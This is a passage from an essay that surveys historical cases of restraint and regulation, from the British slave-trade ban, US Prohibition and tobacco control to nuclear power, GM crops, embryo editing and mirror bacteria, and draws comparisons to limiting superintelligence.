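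This explanation works less well for 1807, when few Dissenters could vote. Of the more than 650 members of the Commons, about 30 were then firmly committed to abolition and roughly 20 to 36 to the planters. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the other members needed to show a restless country that Parliament could respond to it. Banning a trade whose effects were mostly overseas was a smaller concession than giving more people the vote. The 390,000 signatures of 1792 mattered because politicians had learned from them how popular a ban would be.

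Some newer evidence gives principle a larger role. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the expensive naval patrols. According to Marginal Revolution, they found that ideology best explained which members supported the patrols. This is consistent with the account based on leverage, since a member with strong principles about slavery might owe his seat to voters who shared them.

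Moral feeling therefore seems to have been necessary but not enough. Most Britons disapproved of slavery for decades before Parliament acted, which it did when a government needed what the abolitionists could offer. The abolitionists' leverage also had limits. In 1846 the demand for cheap sugar finally outweighed it, and Parliament began to equalize the sugar duties. *The role of ethical consumption in promoting democratic sustainability* (2025) reports that "free-grown" sugar gradually disappeared from British shops after 1840. Slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year by the end of the decade, partly because Britons were buying more sugar from Brazil and Cuba.

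Restraint was also easier for Britain because its power did not depend on sugar. Its share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850 as its rivals kept using slaves, much as Allan Dafoe's account of competition would predict. But British West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4% of national income, and neither the country's factories nor its fleet relied on it, so Britain could lose the sugar market and remain the world's strongest naval power. Giving up something its military strength depended on would have been far riskier.

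### The United States

The United States banned the import of slaves from January 1808, the first date its constitution allowed. Slavery then grew as cotton farming expanded. The census counted about 1.2 million slaves in 1810 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Most of the increase came from births, because the law made the children of slaves slaves too. Many slave owners in Virginia had supported the ban because it raised the price of the people they sold to planters farther south.

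Growing cotton did not require slavery. Wright points out that free farmers could grow it efficiently on farms of any size, and that its price returned to the prewar level after slavery ended. But slave owners had a great deal of money at stake and the political power to protect it. Abolishing slavery lawfully would have required a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from three-quarters of the states, and almost half the states allowed slavery for most of this period. American abolitionists had churches, pamphlets and petitions like those in Britain, but their opponents controlled state governments.

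Paying the owners would also have been far harder in the United States. American slaves had a market value of around $3 billion in 1860, well over half of the country's yearly output, while Britain had paid its slave owners 5% of its own. In 1862 Congress compensated owners in the District of Columbia, which had only about 3,000 slaves. Abraham Lincoln also offered money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but even Delaware, with fewer than 2,000 slaves, refused. Slavery ended in Delaware only in December 1865, after a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

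## Alcohol and tobacco

The Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery, was the first part of the US Constitution to restrict private citizens as well as governments. The Eighteenth Amendment also restricted both, banning the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Churches had campaigned for both amendments. But Americans repealed national Prohibition after less than 14 years. Limits on tobacco came much more slowly, and most have lasted.

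### Winning with a minority

Americans began organizing against alcohol in the 1820s. By the 1890s the temperance movement had hundreds of thousands of supporters but was far from winning a national ban. The historian Daniel Okrent thinks its leaders had too many aims (*Wayne B. Wheeler*, Smithsonian magazine). The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, for example, also campaigned for vegetarianism and government ownership of utilities.

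The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, wanted only to get rid of alcohol. Its speakers went from church to church recruiting people who would vote on that one issue. The league then supported any candidate who favored Prohibition, regardless of his party or how much he drank, according to *Going Dry*, published by the US National Endowment for the Humanities. "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities," the league's chief strategist, Wayne Wheeler, told a reporter.

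Suppose 49% of voters prefer one candidate, 45% prefer the other, and the remaining 6% care only about alcohol. That 6% can elect either candidate. In a referendum on banning alcohol, the same people would cast only 6% of the votes.

In Ohio the league opposed 70 sitting legislators, nearly half the total, and all of them lost. In 1905 it opposed the governor, Myron Herrick, who had signed its bill letting towns vote to ban alcohol sales, but only after insisting on changes. When the brewers' association wrote privately to its members asking them to help Herrick, Wheeler obtained the letter and sent thousands of copies to churches for the Sunday before the election. Herrick lost, although every other Republican running statewide won. AI super PACs also target individual candidates, but they do it by paying for advertising rather than by mobilizing voters as the league did.

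The league's allies agreed on a ban but had little else in common. The social worker Jane Addams had seen what drunkenness did to the urban poor. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, thought that employers benefited from keeping workers drunk, and the Ku Klux Klan associated alcohol with immigrants. Their agreement, like that of Cass Sunstein's neighbors about the owl, did not depend on shared values.

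The league also avoided becoming tied to one party. In the House, 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans voted for the Eighteenth Amendment, and 64 Democrats and 62 Republicans voted against it (García-Jimeno, 2011, *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*). By then almost 80% of US counties had some form of Prohibition, up from 15% at most in 1900. Many of those counties had few people, so the figure exaggerates how much of the country had agreed.

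### Replacing the liquor tax

Boudreaux and Pritchard calculate in *The Price of Prohibition* that alcohol taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue in the decades before World War I. Anyone who proposed a national ban had to explain how the government would manage without the money, and a federal income tax offered an answer. The league had helped win the constitutional amendment that allowed the tax, and in April 1913, two months after the amendment's ratification, it made national Prohibition its goal.

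The income tax raised little at first, bringing in $71 million in 1914, compared with about $519 million from customs duties and alcohol. That December the House voted 197 to 190 for a Prohibition amendment, far short of the two-thirds it needed. After the United States entered the war, Congress raised income taxes steeply in October 1917 and sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states two months later. In 1918 taxes on incomes and profits raised $2.3 billion, nearly four times as much as customs and alcohol together.

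The timing fits the idea that Congress would not ban alcohol until it could afford to, but the war helped the league in other ways. Many big brewers had German names, and a Senate inquiry that Wheeler had secretly instigated found that brewers were funding a German-American organization and had secretly paid for newspapers. The league had already done well in the November 1916 elections, before the country entered the war, and Wheeler later claimed he knew on election night that the new Congress would propose the amendment. He was probably right, but the 36 states that ratified it in 394 days would surely have taken longer without the war.

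### How much people drank

Prohibition did not forbid drinking, so people could finish what they already owned, and the Yale Club in New York stocked enough to last until repeal. Doctors prescribed whiskey, and farmers turned their fruit into hard cider. Since nobody kept records of illegal sales, economists estimate consumption from its effects, such as arrests for drunkenness and deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause.

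In 1991 Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to between 60% and 70%. It stayed almost the same just after repeal and took about another decade to recover fully. The lack of a jump at repeal suggests that the law was no longer holding drinking down by 1933, though the Depression may have left people unable to pay for more.

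Later estimates of the effect are mostly smaller. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10% to 20%. Those deaths had already begun to fall before 1920, so a simple comparison of before and after overstates the law's effect. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, thought the law might have slightly increased drinking. But *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) found that the dry laws of 1900 to 1920 significantly reduced deaths. People born in places under Prohibition also lived about two months longer in old age, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025), which attributes this to mothers drinking less during pregnancy. Prohibition probably reduced drinking, though much less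 by the late 1920s than at the start.

### Why repeal came in 1933

Alcohol had become a business for criminals. In the 2016 published version of his study, García-Jimeno attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to the enforcement of Prohibition. He used data on American cities to separate people's moral views of alcohol, which change slowly, from their beliefs about what a ban would do, which can change fast. People who disliked alcohol had expected the ban to reduce crime. When crime rose, many of them turned against the law without changing their minds about drinking. John D. Rockefeller, a lifelong opponent of alcohol, gave up on Prohibition for this reason. In referendums on alcohol, the "wet" vote rose by about 10 percentage points in the South, 20 in the West and Midwest, and 30 in the Northeast.

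Boudreaux and Pritchard doubt that this was enough. Legislators often leave unpopular laws on the books and stop enforcing them, as several states did with their laws against adultery, and few Americans called for outright repeal before 1930. Then the government lost revenue. By 1933 income tax receipts, adjusted for prices, were 60% below their 1930 level. Congress proposed repeal that February, and the states ratified it in December. Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% in 1936. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House said afterward that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken at least ten more years.

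The two explanations are compatible. Crime made voters willing to end Prohibition, and the Depression led Congress to act when it did. Lost revenue alone would hardly have persuaded three-quarters of the states to legalize alcohol if their voters had still wanted to ban it.

The failure of Prohibition made milder measures harder to pass. According to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, from the 1930s through the 1960s Americans generally ignored the problems that alcohol caused, partly because many took repeal as proof that government should not legislate morals.

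### From vice to disease

Reformers also campaigned to prohibit cigarettes, which in 1900 were stigmatized and used by few Americans (Brandt 2009, *The Cigarette Century*). Lucy Page Gaston, for example, told boys that cigarettes would ruin their character. From the 1890s to the early 1920s, about 15 states banned the sale of cigarettes. But the army gave cigarettes to soldiers in World War I, women took up smoking, and by 1927 all of those states had repealed their bans. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 45% of American adults said they had smoked in the past week.

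The campaign against smoking, which succeeded, began with doctors. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 similar men who had other illnesses. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the other men. American researchers published similar results the same year, and in 1953 another team produced tumors in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar.

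That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying that the evidence was not conclusive and promising to pay for research. The companies did fund real scientists, often to study other possible causes of cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." The companies did not need to show that cigarettes were safe, because a smoker who heard that experts disagreed had a reason to put off quitting, and a legislator had a reason to wait for more research.

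The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, appointed a committee to settle the question. After studying the evidence for about 18 months, it reported in January 1964 that men who smoked died of lung cancer at a rate 1,000% higher than non-smokers did. Brandt writes that officials had put up no-smoking signs in the auditorium for the press conference, and that reporters smoked in the corridor outside.

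The report was front-page news, but the first law it produced, in 1965, required only a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped states from requiring a stronger one. Congress also banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio starting in 1971. These are level 3 rules, and smoking fell slowly under them, from 42% of adults in 1965 to 37% in 1974.

### Harm to people who don't smoke

As long as smokers seemed to harm only themselves, tobacco companies could say that smoking was a free choice. In 1971 Clara Gouin, a mother in Maryland whose daughter was allergic to smoke, started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, which demanded clean air for nonsmokers. Minnesota passed a law in 1975 that required no-smoking areas in most public places. In 1978 the Roper polling firm warned the tobacco industry that concern about other people's smoke was the most dangerous threat the industry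 had yet faced.

There was little medical evidence at that point. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a study of more than 91,000 Japanese wives, in which non-smokers married to heavy smokers were more likely to die of lung cancer. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that breathing other people's smoke causes disease. Flight attendants, who could not step outside, became some of the best-known victims. By 1990, when about 26% of adults smoked, Congress had banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights. California extended its workplace ban to bars in 1998. Such bans are level 4 limits on where people may smoke.

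Harm to third parties also changed the lawsuits against tobacco companies. Smokers and their families had sued since 1954, but by the early 1990s the industry had not paid any of them damages, because jurors tended to blame the smoker. In 1994 Mississippi, a plaintiff that had never chosen to smoke, sued for the cost of treating poor people with smoking-related illnesses. That year the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and leaked documents showed that a Brown & Williamson lawyer had privately called it an addictive drug in 1963.

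Other states followed Mississippi. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up billboards and cartoon characters, and closed the institutes through which they had promoted doubt. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, and taxes raised them further. Economists estimate that in rich countries a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. About 24% of American adults smoked in 1998, and about 11% in 2023.

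Unlike Prohibition, these measures raised money for governments. A state could discourage smoking by taxing cigarettes and still balance its budget, so a recession gave it no reason to repeal the tax. But the settlement payments depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell, which gives states a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

### Did the moral feeling come first?

The psychologist Rozin (1997) considered smoking the clearest American example of moralization at the time. He argued that evidence of harm to others made smoking immoral, which allowed governments and employers to restrict it. Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue* describes later studies that support part of this argument. They found that people moralize health behaviors that they think cause harm.

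In 1999 Rozin and Leher Singh tested the idea by asking American college students and their older relatives how immoral, disgusting and unhealthy they thought smoking was. People who thought smoking immoral also tended to find it disgusting, and their moral views were more closely related to disgust than to their beliefs about health. This suggests that people had come to disapprove of smoking for reasons beyond health. But the survey was taken in the late 1990s, when indoor smoking laws were already common, so it can't show whether moral feeling caused those laws.

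Other evidence suggests that much of the moral feeling came after the laws. In 1987, 12 years after Minnesota's law, only 17% of Americans told Gallup they wanted smoking completely banned in restaurants. By 2005 a majority did. Ireland provides a better test because its ban on smoking in pubs began on a single day in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed Irish smokers before the ban and again about nine months after it. Even among these smokers, support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%.

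Campaigners against smoking needed only enough annoyed non-smokers to pass a modest rule, not a majority who thought smoking was wrong. Living under the rule then persuaded many others. Prohibition turned supporters against it because they saw the crime that followed.

### Bans that begin with children

Britain has gone further than indoor bans. A law that received royal assent on 29 April 2026 makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). According to ASH's *The Tobacco and Vapes Act*, the sales ban starts on 1 January 2027, the day the oldest people it covers turn 18. Nobody therefore loses an existing right to buy cigarettes. The country's 5.3 million smokers can carry on, though three-quarters of smokers wish they had never started, according to Cancer Research UK, whereas few drinkers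 in 1920 felt that way about beer.

In December 2022, New Zealand passed a ban with the same birth date. The law would also have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes. The National Party voted against it, won the election of October 2023 and formed a coalition with two smaller parties that also wanted to repeal it. Parliament repealed the law in February 2024, before the sales ban had started. New Zealanders are unlikely to have changed their minds about smoking in those 14 months, but the new finance minister had tax cuts to fund and said that revenue from tobacco sales would help.

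The British ban looks safer because a Conservative prime minister proposed it and a Labour government passed it. The University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act* mentions one other country with such a policy, the Maldives, which enacted it in 2025. Enforcement will become more awkward as the affected group ages, since a British shopkeeper in 2040 will have to sell tobacco to a 32-year-old but not to a 30-year-old.

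The time from campaign to binding limit depends heavily on which campaign one starts with:

| Campaign | Began | Binding limit | Lag | What became of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperance societies | 1820s | National Prohibition, 1920 | About 95 years | Repealed in 1933 |
| Anti-Saloon League | 1893 | National Prohibition, 1920 | 27 years | Repealed in 1933 |
| Cigarettes as a vice | 1880s | State sales bans, from the 1890s | About 10 years | All repealed by 1927 |
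| Rights of non-smokers | 1971 | Minnesota's indoor smoking law, 1975 | 4 years | Made stricter in 2007 |
| Cigarettes as a cause of cancer | 1950 | UK generational sales ban, 2027 | 77 years | Not yet tested |

Only one campaign discussed here won a lasting limit within a few years. The people harmed could complain in person, and the campaign asked for very little. A campaign to limit superintelligence would have neither advantage, though the limit, like the British tobacco law, would not take away anything people already use.

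Industry money slowed both campaigns but did not stop them. Brewers and cigarette companies had far more to lose than their opponents, and both suffered when the public found out what they had secretly paid for. Neither industry could claim that the country would be weaker without it. Wheeler's allies said that sober workers would help to win the war, and smoking less does not put Britain at a military disadvantage.

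## Nuclear power, modified crops and genetic engineering

Barnett and colleagues claim that people can delay a useful technology but cannot forgo it. Nuclear power, modified crops and genetic engineering are a better test of this claim than tobacco, because they offered the prospect of cheap power, food and medicine to whoever developed them, whereas a country gives up very little by smoking less.

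### Counting what nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. English inventors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A longer list has about 160 candidates, but Maas says many of them need much more investigation.

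AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then studied the promising ones. By April 2023 they had finished studying three cases: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

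Maas thinks such lists undercount restraint. People remember the weapons that states built, while abandoned proposals appear mostly in footnotes, and anyone who finds one may assume it would never have worked. The lists can also overcount restraint. Maas includes early electric cars, which he says lost their market partly because buyers thought gasoline cars were more masculine, but the short range of electric cars is a simpler explanation.

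Neither list can show how often restraint happens, because nobody counted the technologies that went ahead. It is also hard to estimate what an unused technology would have been worth. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the main reason for doubt. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell, so a company that passes up that benefit isn't resisting much temptation.

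Nuclear power is still the most useful of the three cases, because some rich countries built many reactors while others stopped.

### Why France built reactors and the United States stopped

Arab oil producers cut their output in October 1973, and by January the price of a barrel had risen from $2.90 to $11.65. France had almost no oil of its own, and in March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced 80 new reactors without public debate. France eventually built 59, and by 1990 they supplied about 75% of its electricity, according to the Sentience Institute study *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption* (Mohorčich, 2017). President Richard Nixon responded to the same crisis with a plan for 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the United States never had more than 112.

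Both countries had protests, so protest alone can't explain this difference. In the early 1960s, residents near San Francisco stopped a plant at Bodega Bay. The National Academies point out that opposition is expensive for builders while they are choosing a site, because a project is often especially vulnerable at that stage. French protesters had less influence, because engineers in Paris made the decisions and local representatives saw it as their job to explain the government's wishes to citizens.

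Accidents explain less of nuclear power's decline than people often think. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 seemed to confirm opponents' warnings, though it killed nobody. But by then American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and they eventually canceled every one they had ordered since 1974. France had a partial meltdown in 1969 and continued its nuclear program. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, French support for nuclear power fell to 46%, but it began to recover within six months.

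Cost was a more direct cause in the United States. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes the increases to safety rules that became stricter every few years and sometimes changed during construction, forcing builders to redo finished work. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* reports that the physicist Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of the industry, denies that regulation caused the overruns, but it disputes his view.

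In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of those engineers were needed to satisfy regulators, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute. But bad management and one-off designs must have contributed too. Many American utilities built their own designs, while France chose one basic design and one utility, and its costs rose more slowly. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. American utilities also had cheap coal, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973.

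Protest probably hurt nuclear power mainly through regulation and delay. Once construction slowed, builders also had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply. The American rules were at level 3 on the scale of constraint, since no federal law forbade new reactors. Yet the United States has completed only two reactors whose construction began after 1978, both in Georgia and both started in 2013.

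### Germany's exit and its price

Italy and Germany went further and gave up nuclear power, which is level 4. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its reactors by 1990. In Germany, a local fight over a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped to create the Green Party. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the life of Germany's reactors in 2010, but she reversed that decision after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011.

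Merkel asked a commission on ethics for advice. Its members, who included a cardinal and several professors, agreed that Germany had safer alternatives and should leave nuclear power within a decade, but they disagreed about the reasons. Some thought a possible nuclear catastrophe ruled out the technology whatever its benefits, while others wanted to compare its risks with those of coal and gas. This was what Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. In June 2011 the German parliament voted for the exit by 513 to 79, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

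According to a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha that AI Impacts cites, closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs. It also caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 early deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. By comparison, the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. The study valued the avoided waste and accident risk at only about $0.2 billion.

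AI Impacts also estimates what the United States lost by making reactors so expensive. If nuclear power replaced coal for 20% of the country's electricity, it would save $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. Replacing gas would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money. The estimate of lives saved by replacing coal is about right for the recent past but much too high for today. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that soot from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, when coal supplied half the country's electricity. Replacing two-fifths of that coal would have saved about 17,000 lives a year. By 2020 all the remaining coal plants caused only about 1,600 deaths.

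### Data centers bring old reactors back

Opinion has since moved toward nuclear power. Breakthrough Journal's *Five “Pro-Nuclear But” Myths*, written by a supporter of nuclear power, claims that opponents of the technology have largely lost. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that criticized the industry for decades, now supports reopening closed reactors. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government proposed allowing reactors again.

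Climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made reactors more attractive, and AI companies then offered to pay for them. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, and planned to restart it in 2027. Meta and Google made similar deals for other existing plants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months. New construction remains slow, but buyers with enough money have begun to undo a restraint that was largely financial.

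### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

In the summer of 1996, British shoppers bought more of a tomato paste labeled as genetically altered than of any competing brand. Three years later, nearly every big supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe had renounced genetically modified ingredients. Mohorčich (2018) explains how this happened so fast in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*.

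The British government announced in March 1996 that mad cow disease might have infected people, after years of saying that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with modified crops, but many consumers stopped trusting officials on food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Press coverage also increased, and opposition grew most where there was more coverage, even when it was not especially negative.

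Campaigners then put pressure on supermarkets. A few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed fiercely on quality, so none of them wanted to be the last to sell a product that worried people. After Iceland, a British chain, dropped modified ingredients from its own brand, the others soon followed. Giving in cost them little because they could buy ordinary soy and corn instead. Their suppliers then had to ask farmers, including those outside Europe, for unmodified crops.

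Approvals of new modified crops ended in a similar way. Companies had to apply to sell each crop, and any EU member state could ask for more evidence of safety. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied skeptical governments with scientific papers and experts to support these requests. One campaigner recalled that the applications were "really quite sketchy", which made them easy to criticize. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would accept no more until Europe had new rules on labeling and tracing, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

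The European Union never passed a law halting approvals of modified products, but a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that there had been a general moratorium (WTO 2006). The European Commission maintained that it had never banned safe products and pointed to more than 30 it had approved (CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*). In practice the halt was a level 4 limit on new products. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the labeling rules passed, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of corn.

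### Why American farmers kept planting

By 2006 almost 90% of American soy and 60% of American corn was genetically modified. American regulators judged a crop by the finished product, while the EU had given genetic engineering itself extra scrutiny since 1990. Processors rather than supermarkets held most of the power in the American food business, so worried shoppers had less influence over what farmers planted. Much of the modified crop also became animal feed, oil or syrup, and few people thought about where the syrup in their soda came from.

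Many Americans objected to genetically modified food on moral grounds. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of a US sample opposed it. About 71% of those opponents, or 45% of everyone, said it should be prohibited however great its benefits and however small its risks. That is a much larger share than objected to AI on principle in the Wisconsin survey. Yet this opposition had almost no effect on what farmers grew, except where campaigners found a company that was worried about its brand. For example, fast-food suppliers told farmers they were worried about campaigns against modified french fries, and farmers gave up the modified potato.

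### The cost in food, and Europe's second thoughts

In 2011 researchers at the University of Reading estimated that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year because they could not grow modified crops. Critics think the harm was greater in poor countries. The United States told the WTO panel that Europe's halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict trade and research (UNCTAD). Farmers who exported to Europe had good reason to fear losing their buyers.

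The critics' favorite example is Golden Rice, which Swiss and German scientists modified around 2000 to supply vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills many children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because the rice was delayed. But Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that opponents were not the main obstacle. The first version contained too little of the nutrient, and later ones yielded less than ordinary rice in trials. Opponents have had more effect since then. After the Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, they sued, and a court stopped its cultivation in 2024.

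The EU has now loosened its rules for some newer crops. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Europe's highest court ruled in 2018 that the old law covered such plants, which led to a campaign to change it. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation meant to make farming more innovative and competitive, according to its *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

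Lithuania's Ministry of Environment explains in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) that plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding will count as roughly conventional. Governments may still ban cultivation of the other edited plants, and organic farmers may not use either kind. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force (ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that environmental groups call the rules deregulation by the back door. But crops that contain genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, so much of the restraint has outlasted the moratorium by more than 20 years.

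### Scientists who stopped themselves

Geneticists were more cautious than the companies that later sold their discoveries. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from two viruses. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but stopped because he feared the altered bacteria might spread to people. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause the most worrying of these experiments. As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied.

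In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. They matched the precautions to the danger and, for some experiments, required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The organizers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings because they wanted agreement on safety within four days. The pause was a voluntary commitment (level 2) and lasted seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants (level 3).

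The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on public money. It also required very little of them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the pause had been a mistake and that the rules wasted time. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Its rivals at Genentech, a new company, made the insulin first, using DNA built from chemicals, which was exempt from the strictest rules. American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. By then the institutes had relaxed most of the rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

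### Edited children

Asilomar's organizers had put off the question of altering human beings, but by 2015 gene editing had become cheap enough to make it urgent. That December, scientists at an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until researchers had shown that editing was safe and effective and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The same month, Congress barred US regulators from considering any application to create such babies, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

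He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, ignored the summit. In November 2018 he revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to keep him from passing it on. The edits also differed from the natural mutation he meant to copy. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed a similar experiment in 2019, his government called it premature, and he did not go ahead.

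A 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none clearly allowed it. This puts much of the world at level 4. Few couples are currently worse off because of these bans, since clinics can usually test embryos for an inherited disease and choose one without it. The exceptions include couples in which both partners have the same recessive disease, such as cystic fibrosis, and so can't conceive an unaffected embryo. Supporters of editing also hope to use it to lower the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease, and the market for that would be much larger.

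In 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, with Sam Altman of OpenAI among its backers. It promised to publish its results and not to create a baby unless research showed that the method was safe. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, also planned to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Many of their members earn a living from gene therapy for existing patients, so they had a commercial as well as an ethical reason to fear another scandal.

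The summit's conditions closely resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence, and nobody has defined "broad societal consensus" either. This vagueness has helped restrain embryo editing, because no scientist has been able to claim that society agreed. Similar vagueness would help AI campaigners only if the burden of proof fell on developers, as it does on scientists who want to edit embryos.

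### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and in principle biologists could assemble a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defense against such a bacterium. Viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't infect it either.

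One of the warning's lead authors, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria and published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check its reasoning. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the warning at Asilomar in February 2025, 50 years after the first meeting there, and later that year in Paris and Manchester. These are public statements and voluntary commitments, levels 1 and 2. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet been strongly tempted to make one.

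Holding back from making mirror bacteria has also meant giving up little so far. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the group wanted that research to continue. Some chemists worry that funders will avoid the whole subject anyway. Mirror bacteria fit Maas's description of technologies that are easier to hold back, since they would take a long time to develop and earn nothing before then. He thinks AI fits it poorly, because a company can sell each model while it works on the next.

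### When restraint is a mistake

| Restraint | Level and duration | Gains forgone |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors in the United States | 3, since the 1970s | Up to $16 billion a year |
| Reactors in Germany | 4, complete since 2023 | $1.6 billion a year for half the reactors |
| New modified crops in the EU | 4 in practice from 1998 to 2004, then mostly 3 | €443 million to €929 million a year |
| Gene-splicing experiments | 2 for seven months, then 3 | Probably small |
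| Edited babies | 4 in most countries with a policy | Small so far |
| Mirror bacteria | 1 and 2 since 2024 | None yet |

The figures are rough because they count only money and come from different methods, but they are tiny compared with what American companies are spending on AI data centers. These cases show that people sometimes hold back a useful technology, though none of the technologies was as tempting as AI.

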